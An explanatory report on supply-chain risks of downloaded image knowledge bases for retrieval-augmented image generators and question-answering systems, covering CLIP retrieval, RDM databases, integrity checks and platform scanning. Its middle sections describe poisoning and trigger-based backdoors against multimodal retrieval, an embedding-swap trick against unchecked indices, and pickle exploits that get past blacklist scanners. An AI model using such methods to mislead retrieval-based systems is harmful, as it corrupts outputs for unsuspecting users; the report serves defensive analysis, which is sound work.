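# Supply-chain risk from downloaded image knowledge bases in retrieval-augmented generation

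## What an image knowledge base is and how a model uses it

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), an AI system searches an external collection each time it receives a request, picks a few items that resemble the request, and passes them to the model along with the request. Developers first used RAG with text. For example, a chatbot that can fetch passages from Wikipedia or a company's manuals can answer questions about facts missing from its training data. For RAG with pictures, the collection is an image knowledge base, a searchable set of images or numerical summaries of images, often with captions. An image generator can use one to find out what a rare bird looks like, and a question-answering program can use one to find a photograph that shows the answer.

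Besides the knowledge base, such a system needs a retriever, the model that compares the request with the entries and picks the closest, and a generator, the model that produces the output. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ImageSentinel*, write the whole arrangement for an image generator in one line:

I_out = G(p, R(p, D))

The retriever R takes the prompt p and the database D and returns a few images. The generator G takes the prompt and those images and returns a picture. The person running the system may not have made any of these parts, and so has to trust whoever did. If they download D from a stranger, the stranger supplies the images that G receives along with the prompt.

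### Embeddings, CLIP and the search for neighbours

To compare a sentence with a photograph, the retriever turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that marks a position in a space with one dimension per number. A good retriever places similar content close together.

The usual retriever is CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, or one of its relatives. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images and their accompanying text from the internet, and trained two encoders together, one for images and one for text. Each training step used a batch of N matching pairs, and training raised the similarity between the embeddings of the N true pairs and lowered it for the N² − N wrong pairings. With a batch of 32,768, there were more than a billion wrong pairings at every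 step. After training, a photograph of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" have embeddings close together in one shared space, so a text query can find a picture that has no caption.

The similarity in question is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the two vectors. The value is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out, so only the angle counts.

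Nearest-neighbour search scores the entries against the query and keeps the k highest. Scoring every entry in a large collection is slow, so developers add a search index, a data structure that finds the closest entries (or very nearly the closest) with less computation.

Two dimensions are enough to see how this goes. Let the query point at 0 degrees, and let the database hold three images.

| Image | Angle | Cosine with the query | Rank |
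|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20° | 0.94 | 1 |
| B | 40° | 0.77 | 2 |
| C | 100° | −0.17 | 3 |

With k = 1, the retriever returns image A. With k = 2, it returns A and B. If A and B are deleted, it returns C, which has nothing to do with the query, because the search returns the nearest entry, however distant. A developer can prevent this by setting a minimum score. *ImageRAG* (Shalev-Arkushin, Gal and colleagues, 2025) mentions such a threshold as an option in its design.

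The cosines in the table are much higher than real ones. When Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues measured the CLIP similarity between prompts and the pictures that various models generated from them, the averages ran from about 0.16 to 0.32, or angles between roughly 72 and 81 degrees. Text and images lie far apart in CLIP's space even when they match. Retrieval depends on the order of the images, which the example gets right.

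### Image generators that draw from retrieved images

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and use a network trained on images to remove it in steps until a picture remains. According to *AR-RAG* (2025), early systems that added retrieval to this process fed encoded versions of retrieved images into the denoising, and later ones used a second model to examine the output and refine the choice of references.

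The early design that matters most here is the retrieval-augmented diffusion model, or RDM, from Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*. Its motive was economy. An ordinary generator has to store everything it can draw in its weights. Blattmann and colleagues kept the visual material in a database outside the network and left the network the smaller job of composing scenes from it. Their conditioning formula is

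p(x) = p_θ( x | { φ(y) : y ∈ ξ_k(x, D) } )

Here x is an image, D is the database, and ξ_k is the search that returns the k nearest entries. CLIP's image encoder, φ, turns each retrieved image y into an embedding of 512 numbers, and p_θ is the generator with learned weights θ. The probability of generating x depends on the weights and on the embeddings of the retrieved images.

During training, the search finds the nearest database entries for each training image (four in the main model), and the network learns to recover that image from noise, guided by the entries' embeddings. The network uses these embeddings through cross-attention, which lets each part of the emerging image draw on each embedding. Training changes only θ, while the database, the search and CLIP stay fixed.

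When someone uses the finished model there is no training image to search with, so the text prompt becomes the query. Since CLIP puts text and images in the same space, Blattmann and colleagues could run their model in several modes:

- **Text only.** The generator receives the embedding of the prompt itself, and the system skips the database.
- **Text and neighbours.** The generator receives the prompt's embedding together with those of k − 1 retrieved images.
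- **Neighbours only.** The generator receives the embeddings of k retrieved images, and the prompt serves for nothing but the search.

How much a downloaded database can affect the output depends on the mode. In text-only mode a bad database is harmless, because the system never reads it. In neighbours-only mode the request affects the generator only through the images the search retrieves, so in the three-image example with k = 1, the generator would receive only the embedding of image A. Text-only mode also handled invented subjects such as a zebra-skinned panda best, so retrieval did not always improve quality.

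An RDM needs its own training, but newer designs add retrieval to a standard generator that was not trained for it. In one such system, by Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, the generator first draws a picture from the prompt alone. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and replies in text, then judges whether the picture fits the prompt. If it does, the process stops. Otherwise, the vision-language model lists the missing concepts and writes a detailed caption for each. CLIP embeds those captions and compares them with the images in the database, for which the team mostly used 350,000 pictures from LAION, a large public collection of web images with text. The generator then tries again, using the retrieved images as examples alongside the original prompt. Of the three generators they tested, OmniGen accepts images as input, while SDXL and FLUX needed an add-on module.

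The system consults the database only after a failed first attempt, so the database has the most influence on subjects the generator generates poorly by itself. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, retrieval raised OmniGen's GPTScore, an automatic rating of the output, from 0.07 to 0.56. SDXL scored 0.94 on a dataset of birds without retrieval and gained only 0.03 with it. *ImageRAGTurbo* (2026), which adds retrieval to a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, found a similarly small effect on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The model's match between text and image, measured with CLIP, was 1.37% higher with retrieval than without it. A user who tries out a downloaded knowledge base on common subjects may therefore learn little about its effects.

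The newest variant replaces the downloaded collection with live web search. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild*, Li, Qin and colleagues (2026) study agents that search the web for reference pictures and pass them to an existing generator, so that users can ask for things that appeared only days ago. Their results are still relevant to retrieval in general. On 500 prompts built from news of July 2026, with no attacker involved, systems built around the latest frontier models found a correct reference at most 51.5% of the time, and a small model trained for the task reached 67.2%. A wrong reference is likely to produce a wrong image because, as Li and colleagues also observe, a generator tends to reproduce everything a reference contains, including objects that don't belong in the picture.

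### The database as part of the model

Blattmann and colleagues write in a footnote that the database "is essentially a part of the model weights". The footnote is about storage, not security, but it also describes well what determines the model's behaviour. The database for their main model has 20 million entries of 512 numbers each, or about 10 billion numbers, while the network has 400 million learned parameters. By that count, the database holds about 96% of the numbers used to generate images.

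In one experiment, they took a model trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and replaced its database with the 138,000 images of WikiArt. Without further training, the model began to produce pictures that look like artworks. A swap can also worsen the results. For a model that had used ImageNet as its database during training, switching to the OpenImages collection raised the FID on the validation images from 5.32 to 16.82. FID measures how far generated images lie from real ones, and lower is better. According to the code page for Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, which distributes an RDM, changing the database changes what the model can do, although the learned weights stay the same.

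Checking that the weights file is the one the developers released verifies θ but not D. Anyone who can edit D can change the outputs without a training run or access to the weights. Even a careful user who checks the weights may therefore trust a model whose knowledge base has been altered.

Unlike a change to a network's weights, which can affect every output, a database entry has an effect only when the search returns it. In the three-image example with k = 1, a developer could replace image C with anything at the same angle and the answer to the query would not change. A bad entry therefore does limited damage, and deleting it removes the damage. But it is also hard to notice, because almost no test queries will return it.

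### Systems that answer questions from retrieved images

The other family of systems produces text. A user asks a question, the retriever finds one or more images, and a vision-language model answers with those images as input. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two common ways to retrieve the images.

In caption-based retrieval, a captioning model first writes a description c_i of every image I_i in the collection. The system embeds these descriptions and compares text with text:

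S(q, I_i) = sim( E_t(q), E_t(c_i) )

where q is the question, E_t the text encoder and sim a similarity such as the cosine. In shared-embedding retrieval there are no captions. The system embeds the image itself with an image encoder E_v and compares across the two kinds of content, as CLIP allows:

S(q, I_i) = sim( E_t(q), E_v(I_i) )

In both pipelines, as Liang and colleagues set them up, the caption helps to find the image, but only the image goes to the generator. Take their question "How many toes does a rooster have?" A caption for a photograph of a rooster will mention the rooster but probably not its toes. The word "rooster" is enough for the search to find the photograph, and the generator then uses the feet in the image to answer. The detail that decides the answer is therefore in the image rather than in the text that someone could read in advance, and the attack that Liang and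 colleagues built depends on this separation.

It is not obvious which pipeline finds images better. *RAVID* (2025) reports that Riedler and colleagues compared the two approaches on industrial documents and found that text summaries written by a model performed better than multimodal embeddings, though image retrieval remained difficult. Who controls the match matters more to someone who downloads a collection. If the system searches captions included in the download, the publisher's wording determines which questions lead to which picture. If the user's own captioning model writes the captions, the publisher can influence the match only through the picture. With shared embeddings, the match depends on the image encoder and on whoever supplied it.

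Some systems pair each image with a text and pass both to the generator. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) studies this arrangement. Its queries also combine an image and a text, such as a photograph of a building and the question "Which building is this?" The retriever embeds the query and each entry as a whole, then returns the k entries most similar to the query. In these systems, the publisher's text influences retrieval and also serves as evidence for the generator.

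### What a download contains

"Downloading a knowledge base" can mean downloading any combination of the following parts, which differ in how much a person can check by eye.

| Part | What it is | Can a person inspect it by eye? |
|---|---|---|
| Image files | The pictures themselves | Yes, one at a time, though a small edit is easy to miss |
| Web links | Addresses from which the user fetches the pictures | Only by opening each link, and the result holds only for that moment |
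| Captions | Text that describes or accompanies each picture | Yes, and with the picture alongside one can judge whether they fit |
| Embeddings | A list of numbers for each picture | No, but a user who has the picture and the encoder can recompute them |
| Search index | The data structure that speeds up the search | No, but a user who has the embeddings can rebuild it |
| Retriever | The weights of the encoder that makes the embeddings | No, a user can only test how it behaves |

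The published RDMs show how little of this may be visible. Rombach and colleagues offer the trained weights, two databases of CLIP embeddings from the OpenImages and ArtBench collections, and ready-made search indices for ArtBench. Users build the OpenImages index on their own machines with a script. The official code that Blattmann, Rombach and colleagues (2023) released for the RDM paper also supplies OpenImages and ImageNet as embeddings, so someone who installs a database from either release has no images to look at.

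The loading code for the OpenImages and ArtBench files expects an image identifier and crop coordinates beside each embedding, so a patient user could in principle find the original picture, cut out the same crop, run it through CLIP and compare the numbers. This is a partial remedy, and only as reliable as the user's copy of CLIP. The check matters because the RDM feeds the stored numbers directly to the generator, and nothing in that process requires them to be the embedding of a real picture.

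### Poisoning, backdoors and how to count success

Poisoning means adding or altering entries in a knowledge base so that the system gives outputs an attacker wants. The attacker usually chooses specific requests, called target queries, and an output for each. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the target query is a photograph of the White House with a question about which building it shows, and the chosen output is "Buckingham Palace".

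A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, the trigger, which can be a rare word or a small visual mark. A user who tests the system with normal requests therefore sees normal results. Poisoning can work without a trigger, in which case it affects anyone who asks the target question. An attacker can also combine poisoning with a backdoor by planting an entry that the search returns only for queries containing the trigger.

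Luo and colleagues use this last arrangement to help the owner of a private image collection who suspects that someone has built an image generator on it. Before releasing the collection, the owner adds a few synthetic pictures, each with a random string of letters such as "VasWiW" visible in the scene. The owner later queries the suspected system with those strings. If the system holds the collection, it should retrieve the planted pictures and generate similar ones, and a high average similarity over all the strings counts as evidence of copying. Ordinary users never type these strings, so they notice nothing, which would also help a malicious publisher keep planted pictures hidden.

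Researchers measure attacks by their attack success rate, the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the attacker's intended output. An attack succeeds only if the retriever returns the poisoned entry and the generator then produces that output. Liang and colleagues report a rate for each step and one for both together. Suppose an attacker targets 100 questions, the retriever returns the poisoned image for 80 of them, and the generator gives the intended answer in 60 of those 80 cases. The retrieval rate is 80% and the end-to-end rate is 60%. To measure the generation rate, researchers give the generator the poisoned image for all 100 questions, whether or not the retriever would have returned it. A high generation rate alone is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a running system with a large database.

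Liang and colleagues tried to make poisoned images for 6,046 questions and drew their test cases from the 4,416 (about 73%) that passed an automatic check. Their reason is that an attacker can make the images in advance and discard the failures. However, their success rates cover only attacks with images that one model, Gemma 4-31B, had already accepted as support for the false answer, and the same model later judged whether the attacks had succeeded.

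## Why users download a knowledge base instead of building one

Fang, Sui and colleagues (2026) write in *Retrievals Can Be Detrimental* that people and institutions with limited resources usually download an image database together with its matching retriever, because building a database takes a huge budget. The backdoor attack on RDMs in their paper depends on this habit because the attacker provides the download. But they cite no source for the claim and give no cost. A rough check against the published RDMs suggests that the cost is small for a database of 20 million image crops, the size they used in their own text-to-image experiments.

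### The cost of each step

In the appendix to *Semi-Parametric Neural Image Synthesis* (2022), another version of the RDM paper, Blattmann and colleagues describe how they made their database. They started from OpenImages, a public set of 9 million photographs that measure at least 1,200 pixels on the shorter side. They scaled each photograph to 1,200 pixels and cut two or three random 256-by-256-pixel squares from it, producing 20 million crops.

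Anyone can download the same photographs without a huge budget, though doing so is inconvenient. If the average file is half a megabyte, which is a guess, the whole set is 4.5 terabytes and would take ten hours to download on a one-gigabit connection at full speed. A real download would take longer because servers limit how fast one user can fetch files.

Licensing costs are harder to estimate. The RDM work used public datasets, so it provides no example of them. A company that wants pictures it has the right to use in a product, or good pictures of a narrow subject such as machine parts, can't start from OpenImages and may have to pay photographers and people to sort the results. Blattmann and colleagues suggest that an RDM could make it easier to pay creators for each generated picture, because the system can record which images it retrieved. They add that nobody yet knows how much the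 retrieved images alone contribute to the output.

Storage depends on whether the user keeps pictures or embeddings. An uncompressed crop takes 256 × 256 × 3 bytes, so 20 million of them take 3.9 terabytes. An embedding of 512 numbers at 32 bits takes 2,048 bytes, about a hundredth as much, so 20 million take 41 gigabytes. Blattmann and colleagues report the same rate, 2 gigabytes per million images. Since an RDM needs only the embeddings, a user can crop and embed each photograph as it arrives, then delete it.

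The time to compute the embeddings depends on the graphics processor, the version of CLIP and how fast the machine can read image files. The RDM papers don't report this time, so the table assumes two speeds. The first row is the LAION subset that Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues used, with an assumed 512 numbers per image. The last row is the database of a larger RDM. Rombach, Blattmann and Ommer (2022) trained that model with 768 numbers per image in *Text-Guided Synthesis of Artistic Images with Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models*.

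| Collection | Entries | Embeddings at 32 bits | Time at 100 images a second | Time at 1,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION subset | 350,000 | 0.7 GB | 58 minutes | 6 minutes |
| OpenImages crops | 20 million | 41 GB | 2.3 days | 5.6 hours |
| LAION database of the larger RDM | 1.9 billion | 5.8 TB | 220 days | 22 days |

On the hosting platform Replicate, anyone can run afiaka87's *retrieval-augmented-diffusion*, an RDM, at a listed cost of about $0.048 a run on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Runs typically finish within 35 seconds, so A100 time costs about $5 an hour, or somewhat more if most runs are shorter. At that rate, embedding the 20 million crops would cost around $30 at the faster speed and $280 at the slower one. Training the main RDM took 48 days of A100 time, so embedding adds only about 5% to the computation even at the slower speed.

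Building the index probably adds little time because it involves no neural network, though the code page doesn't say how long it takes. For a database as large as OpenImages, the build script that Rombach and colleagues distribute sorts the vectors into groups and makes a compressed copy of each one. A search can then quickly find the best candidates and compare only those exactly. The user does need a machine with enough memory to hold the vectors. Searching is fast. Blattmann and colleagues retrieved the 20 entries nearest to a query, out of 20 million, in 0.95 milliseconds.

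*Prototype-Guided Diffusion* (2025) lists large memory, slow retrieval and costly infrastructure among the drawbacks of RDMs. The measured search time contradicts the complaint about speed, at least for a database of 20 million images. The complaint about cost is fair for billions of images, and Blattmann and colleagues concede that storing and searching an index of that size can become quite costly. The claim about huge budgets therefore holds for web-scale databases, and probably for collections that someone has to license or select by hand, but not for a database of 20 million public photographs. Collecting those files is probably more work than computing the embeddings, and a small laboratory could do both within a week or so.

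Cheaper hardware will not eliminate the risk, because downloading a knowledge base would still be easier than building one. An 11-gigabyte file takes about a minute and a half to download on a one-gigabit connection.

### What is in the 11-gigabyte file

Rombach and colleagues provide the OpenImages database as a file on their code page. They say the file is about 11 gigabytes and the index that users build from it is about 21 gigabytes. Neither figure matches the 41 gigabytes that 20 million embeddings should take.

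Lower precision seems to explain part of the gap. At 16 bits per number instead of 32, 20 million embeddings of 512 numbers take 20.5 gigabytes. That is almost exactly the size of the index, but probably by coincidence, because the weights on the code page belong to the larger RDM. For that model, Rombach and colleagues list a bigger version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, whose embeddings have 768 numbers. A search program can't compare a query of 768 numbers with entries of 512, so the entries in the download must have 768 too. At that length, 20 million of them would take 15 gigabytes even at 8 bits per number, which is more than the whole download.

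The file therefore probably holds fewer entries. Dividing the two sizes by the bytes per entry gives

21 GB / (768 × 4 bytes) ≈ 6.8 million entries

11 GB / (768 × 2 bytes) ≈ 7.2 million entries

The code page doesn't say how many entries there are, but about 7 million would fit both sizes if the download stores each number at 16 bits and the index stores it at 32. The build script fits this reading, since the exact comparison at the end of a search needs a full copy of the vectors. The true count may be slightly lower than this estimate because the compressed copies also take some space.

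A user who downloads this file and assumes it is the 20-million-entry database from the paper is probably wrong. Ommer Lab, the research group behind the RDM, published a second release for the original model, and its file server has folders for OpenImages and ImageNet databases dated 5 April 2023. Two different OpenImages databases are therefore available. Because the download commands on the code page include no checksum, users can't easily confirm which one they have or whether it is intact.

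### Reasons that have little to do with cost

Ready-made databases are attractive partly because they change what a model can do. The code page also offers ArtBench, a collection of artworks, as ten separate databases, one for each style from baroque to ukiyo-e, which together take about 82 megabytes. A user who wants surrealist pictures can select the surrealist database without changing the model.

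Rombach and colleagues tested whether switching the database works better than adding "in the style of ..." to the prompt. They generated 70 pictures per style with each method and used a classifier to judge the style. Switching the database almost always did better. The classifier picks the right style for only 77% of real artworks, so the comparison is stronger evidence of which method is better than of how good either one is. According to the code page, because these databases are small, they suit abstract ideas and give poor control over the details of a picture.

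Other groups value the same property. *PixARG* (2026) describes KNN-Diffusion, a system from the same year as the RDM, as able to switch to a new kind of image when the user just replaces the database. Replacing the database has limits, though. When Blattmann and colleagues gave their RDM a collection of cartoons, it had trouble drawing a convincing giraffe, which they attributed to the concept being absent from its training.

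Users might also want a database that someone else has already cleaned. Blattmann and colleagues point out that removing harmful pictures from the database could be a cheaper way to offer a safe model than retraining it on filtered data. They also note that a database containing only harmful content is an easy way to build a toxic model. Users who download a database because it is supposed to be clean can't easily check that it is, so they are relying on the provider.

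Researchers also download knowledge bases so that they can compare their results with published ones. Fang and colleagues chose ImageNet and the 20 million OpenImages crops to match the RDM paper. Rebuilding the crops from the same photographs wouldn't give the same database, because Blattmann and colleagues cut them at random places. Crop size also affects quality. In a test with pictures of dogs, an RDM with crops of 64 by 64 pixels did worse than an ordinary diffusion model with 1.3 times as many parameters, while RDMs with larger crops clearly did better than that model. Blattmann and colleagues left open whether choosing crops more systematically would help further. Downloading a database that works saves the user from repeating some of this trial and error.

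Fang and colleagues also claim that users download the retriever along with the database, but this case supports that less well. The RDM code loads OpenAI's standard CLIP, and the laboratory offers no retriever of its own. Users have to match the version of CLIP to the database, as the mismatch between 512 and 768 numbers shows, but they can get it from OpenAI. The attack that Fang and colleagues study needs a provider who releases a specially trained retriever, which the laboratory did not do.

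### Ready-made databases and hosted search

Users can also download embeddings other than the OpenImages and ArtBench files. One retrieval program on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for instance, downloads an index of CC12M, a public set of about 12 million web images, when it can't find a copy on the user's machine. Someone who runs such a program may rely on a third party's database without ever having decided to trust it.

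Users of a hosted system don't download anything. The RDM on Replicate searches a database by default and passes 10 results to the generator, or up to 20 if the user asks for more. Its databases differ from the laboratory's. The default is a subset of about 4 million LAION images that a trained classifier had rated as attractive. Another contains about 700,000 synthetic embeddings generated directly by a model. These have no source images, so nobody can check them by recomputing the embeddings. This doesn't indicate bad intent, since afiaka87 describes the database openly and synthetic embeddings can guide a generator perfectly well. But it means that a legitimate database can look the way a manipulated one might, as a list of vectors that match no real image.

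Other services return pictures or links and let the customer decide how to use them. Replicate's *Automating image collection* shows how to search LAION-5B, a version of LAION with billions of images, through a hosted tool called clip-retrieval. For each match, the tool returns a caption, an identification number, a similarity score and a web address. The collection exists because few people could assemble one like it. According to the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, its makers wanted an open alternative to private collections such as the 400 million image-text pairs used to train CLIP, when the closest public set had 100 million images and videos. With hosted search, the customer doesn't have to store or index the collection, which are the expensive parts at this size.

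The drawback is that the operator can switch the service off. *Exploring the training data behind Stable Diffusion* describes a free search engine that Willison built for about 12 million LAION images. According to a note of 20 December 2023 on the same page, it is no longer available. The engine searched captions by keyword and served people curious about training data, so probably few systems depended on it, but any generator that did would have lost its knowledge base.

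Building a searchable image collection has become a routine task with public instructions. A guide from SkyPilot, which makes software for running AI jobs on rented machines, shows how to embed images with CLIP and store the results in a vector database. A user who follows it still depends on others for the images and for CLIP, but no longer has to trust embeddings someone else computed.

### How common the practice is

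The available numbers measure interest in the code better than use of the databases. On Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source projects, the official RDM repository had 125 stars (bookmarks) and 8 forks (copies of the code) in March 2025, and it was last changed in April 2023. The latent diffusion repository, which also contains the RDM scripts, has 12,850 stars and 1,617 forks on the same service. Most of that interest is probably unrelated to retrieval, because the repository also holds the earlier latent diffusion models.

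The hosted RDM provides the most direct evidence of use, with 38,400 runs, which would cost about $1,800 in total at the listed price. One customer could account for a large share of the runs, and users can turn the database off, so far fewer people may have received pictures based on these embeddings than the run count suggests. Still, the runs show that some people generate images from a database that neither they nor the model's developers assembled.

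None of this shows how many deployed products use a third party's image database. A company can download the files once to its own servers and never appear in any public count. Its customers can't tell from a picture which database the system searched. The planted pictures that Luo and colleagues designed would expose a copied collection only if its owner had added them before release.

The RDM databases are also an ageing example. Newer systems, such as the one from Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, work with a few hundred thousand images, which a user can embed in an hour. The agents that Li and colleagues study search the live web and need no stored collection. The RDM release doesn't show that thousands of companies are running someone else's embeddings. Many users may still depend on third-party images, despite the 125 stars, because a system that searches the web takes all its references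 from strangers.

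## What publishers and hosting platforms check

Before a user installs someone else's knowledge base, the publisher and the hosting platform can both check it. An integrity check shows that the file is the one the publisher released, and a provenance check shows who released it. A content check shows some properties of the file's contents, such as whether opening the file will run a program.

The table applies the usual tools to four kinds of manipulation and assumes that the user actually carries out the check.

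| Manipulation | Published checksum | Signature | Malware scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the file on the server after release | Detects it, if the attacker can't also change the checksum | Detects it, if the attacker doesn't have the signing key | Misses it, unless the new file contains harmful code |
| A stranger uploads an altered copy under a similar name | Misses it, because the stranger can publish a matching checksum | Detects it, if the user knows whose signature to expect | Misses it, unless the copy contains harmful code |
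| The publisher hides a program in the index file | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it |
| The publisher includes a misleading image | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Whether the file is unaltered

The RDM release includes no checksums or signatures for its databases, ArtBench search indices or model weights. For each database, Rombach and colleagues list one command that downloads a zip file from the laboratory's server and another that unpacks it. The server doesn't seem to provide checksums either. Ommer Lab's public file listing shows names, dates and sizes, with no checksum files at the top level or in the folder that holds the second release's databases.

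A checksum is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character checksum for a file of any size, and changing one number in one embedding changes the checksum completely. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 checksum. If Rombach and colleagues had published a checksum for the 11-gigabyte OpenImages file, users could have checked their copy in about a minute.

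Where the publisher puts the checksum also matters. If it is on the same server as the file, an attacker who replaces one can replace the other. Rombach and colleagues keep their instructions on GitHub and their files on the laboratory's server, so adding one line with the checksum to the instructions would have forced an attacker to break into both.

Users get two weaker protections. The download addresses use HTTPS, which encrypts the file in transit, and the user's machine confirms that it has reached ommer-lab.com. A zip archive also stores a short error-detecting code for each file, which the unpacking program checks. This should reveal a damaged download, but an attacker who alters a file can easily compute a new code to match.

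The dates in the listing can't show that the older files are still the originals. The folder for the RDM files last changed on 5 April 2023, nine months after Rombach and colleagues announced the release. The reason is probably harmless, because the database folders of the second release have the same date. However, a folder's date usually changes when someone adds or removes a file, but not when someone overwrites one.

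For ArtBench, users download the embeddings and the search index separately, and the script that generates pictures doesn't check that the two files belong together. It gets the row numbers of the nearest entries from the index, then passes the embeddings in those rows of the database file to the generator.

In the earlier example with images A, B and C, the search with k = 1 returned image A. If someone overwrites A's embedding in the database file with C's but leaves the index alone, the search still returns A's row, because the index has its own copy of the old embeddings. The generator then receives the embedding of C, the image least similar to the query. An attacker who can alter only the database file can therefore supply an embedding unrelated to the request. Rebuilding the index from the downloaded embeddings prevents this, because the search then uses the same embeddings as the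 generator.

Hosting platforms make integrity easier to check. Hugging Face stores each repository in Git, a version-control system that identifies every saved state, or commit, by a hash. Users can pin a revision, which means using its hash to request the same commit each time. Otherwise they get the newest version, even if its contents have changed.

Hashes published for one stage of the supply chain can't be used to check files created at a later stage. OpenImages lists an MD5 hash, an older kind of checksum, for each original photograph. Anyone building a database from the photographs can check them against these hashes. People who download the laboratory's embeddings can't do the same, because the crops and embeddings are new files. The hashes also can't reveal that a photograph was misleading from the start, because the unaltered file will still match.

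### Who released it

To sign a release, the publisher computes a hash of it and encodes the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the contents are unchanged and that the holder of the private key signed them. The RDM release has no signature, so a user knows only which server the files came from.

Publishers on Hugging Face can sign their commits. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* says that a signature guarantees where a file came from but not that it is safe, and that a file is probably trustworthy if the user knows and trusts the signer. This advice is reasonable for harmful programs, which an honest publisher is unlikely to include. It is weaker for images, because an honest publisher who collected millions of pictures from the web has not looked at them all and may unknowingly pass on a poisoned one.

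Hugging Face's labels are also easy to misread. allinaigc's *llm_knowledge_base* includes a small search index, and the site shows the word "verified" beside the commit that added it. The word refers to the commit's signature, not to any test of whether the index returns the right entries. Hugging Face also marks some organisations as verified, which helps users tell a laboratory's account from an imitation, but neither label helps much once an attacker has taken over the account.

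A Git signature covers a commit in one repository, but people often copy datasets between servers. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, released a signing tool in 2025 that suits this case better. It hashes every file in a folder, signs the list of hashes and saves the signature as a separate file that can be copied with the folder. The foundation made the tool for models, but it would work equally well for a folder of embeddings. One signature over both the embeddings and the index would have prevented the mismatch described for ArtBench.

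### Whether opening the file runs a program

When hosting platforms check content, they mostly look for harmful programs. A file of numbers can contain one if it is saved as a pickle, a format Python programs often use. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object in memory. Some of these instructions import a function, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. The function can be `exec`, which runs any Python code it receives as text.

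Hugging Face demonstrates this with a file that contains one harmless sentence. A short script adds a call to `exec`. When someone opens the altered file, the added code prints a message, and then the program returns the original sentence. A real attacker would leave out the message, so the user would see only the expected data.

Whether loading a knowledge base can run malicious code depends on the software that saves and loads it. NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, stores ordinary arrays as plain numbers and uses pickle only for arrays of general Python objects. Since version 1.16.3, it has blocked loading pickled objects by default, in response to a reported vulnerability. The RDM databases are NumPy files, and the published script loads them with the default setting. With a current version of NumPy, a manipulated database could mislead the generator but couldn't run code through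 pickle.

The RDM's model weights come from the same server and are more dangerous. PyTorch, the library that loads them, has traditionally used pickle. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict what a pickle file can do, but the RDM instructions date from 2022 and call for versions of several packages from that time, so a user who follows them may well install an old version of PyTorch too.

Search indices are often riskier than arrays, because software for building RAG systems tends to save a pickled table in the same folder as the index to link each vector to its document. LangChain's *load_local* function opens these folders for ScaNN, the search library that the RDM also uses. It refuses to load the pickle file unless users switch on an option called `allow_dangerous_deserialization`. The warning is hard to miss, but people need the same option to open an index they made themselves, so many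 will probably switch it on out of habit.

Other programs have loaded pickle files without asking the user. IBM disclosed in a security bulletin that Langflow Desktop, a program for building RAG systems, did this by default for indices made with FAISS, Meta's search library. A logged-in attacker could upload a crafted pickle file and run code with the privileges of the program's backend. A flaw in LlamaIndex, another toolkit, is even closer to the case of a downloaded knowledge base. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, reports in *CVE-2024-14021* (2026) that versions up to 0.11.6 open a pickle file in one type of index folder without checking it, so an attacker only has to persuade someone to load a prepared folder. INCIBE lists the severity as 8.4 out of 10.

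The US National Vulnerability Database's (NVD) *CVE-2024-5998 Detail* covers a LangChain function for FAISS indices that could let an attacker run system commands. NVD's *CVE-2026-15535 Detail* covers a vulnerability in self-rag, an open-source RAG project, where the attack uses a file named `index_meta.faiss`. Users therefore can't rely on a file's extension to tell whether it is safe to open.

An index file can be dangerous even without pickle. The release notes for *facebookresearch/faiss v1.14.0* list fixes against integer overflows and buffer overflows in the code that loads a saved index. A crafted file can use such bugs to make the program miscalculate a size or write outside the memory set aside for the data. This may crash the program or, in the worst case, let the attacker run code. Downloading plain arrays and building the index locally avoids both the pickled tables and these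 loading errors.

### What Hugging Face scans

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository for malware at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. A scan can take a few minutes. A file without a badge may still be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. When the scanner finds an unsafe file, Hugging Face displays a warning and advises the owner to remove the file.

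The scanner is ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program that doesn't cover pickle exploits. Hugging Face therefore runs a separate scan that reads a pickle file's instructions without executing them, lists the functions the file imports and highlights suspicious ones. In allinaigc's folder, for example, the listing marks `index.faiss` as "Safe" and shows two imports for `index.pkl`, both LangChain classes. Visitors have to decide whether those imports are acceptable.

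Several security companies add their own scans. Protect AI's Guardian looks for exploits in pickle files and in Keras files, another model format, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*. JFrog scans model files and analyses any code it finds, because code inside model weights isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face explains. The broader partnerships matter more for image bases. Cisco announced that it would scan every public file on Hugging Face, including files that aren't models, with an updated version of ClamAV. *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* (Carreira and Quintero) describes continuous scanning of more than 2.2 million public model and dataset repositories against VirusTotal's malware database.

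Public datasets on Hugging Face get a good deal of scanning, but scans for known patterns detect only known attacks. Picklescan, the site's pickle scanner, works from a blacklist of dangerous functions, as Karlo Zanki of the security company ReversingLabs points out in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles*. An attacker who finds a dangerous function that isn't on the list can get past it. Hugging Face warns that its scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

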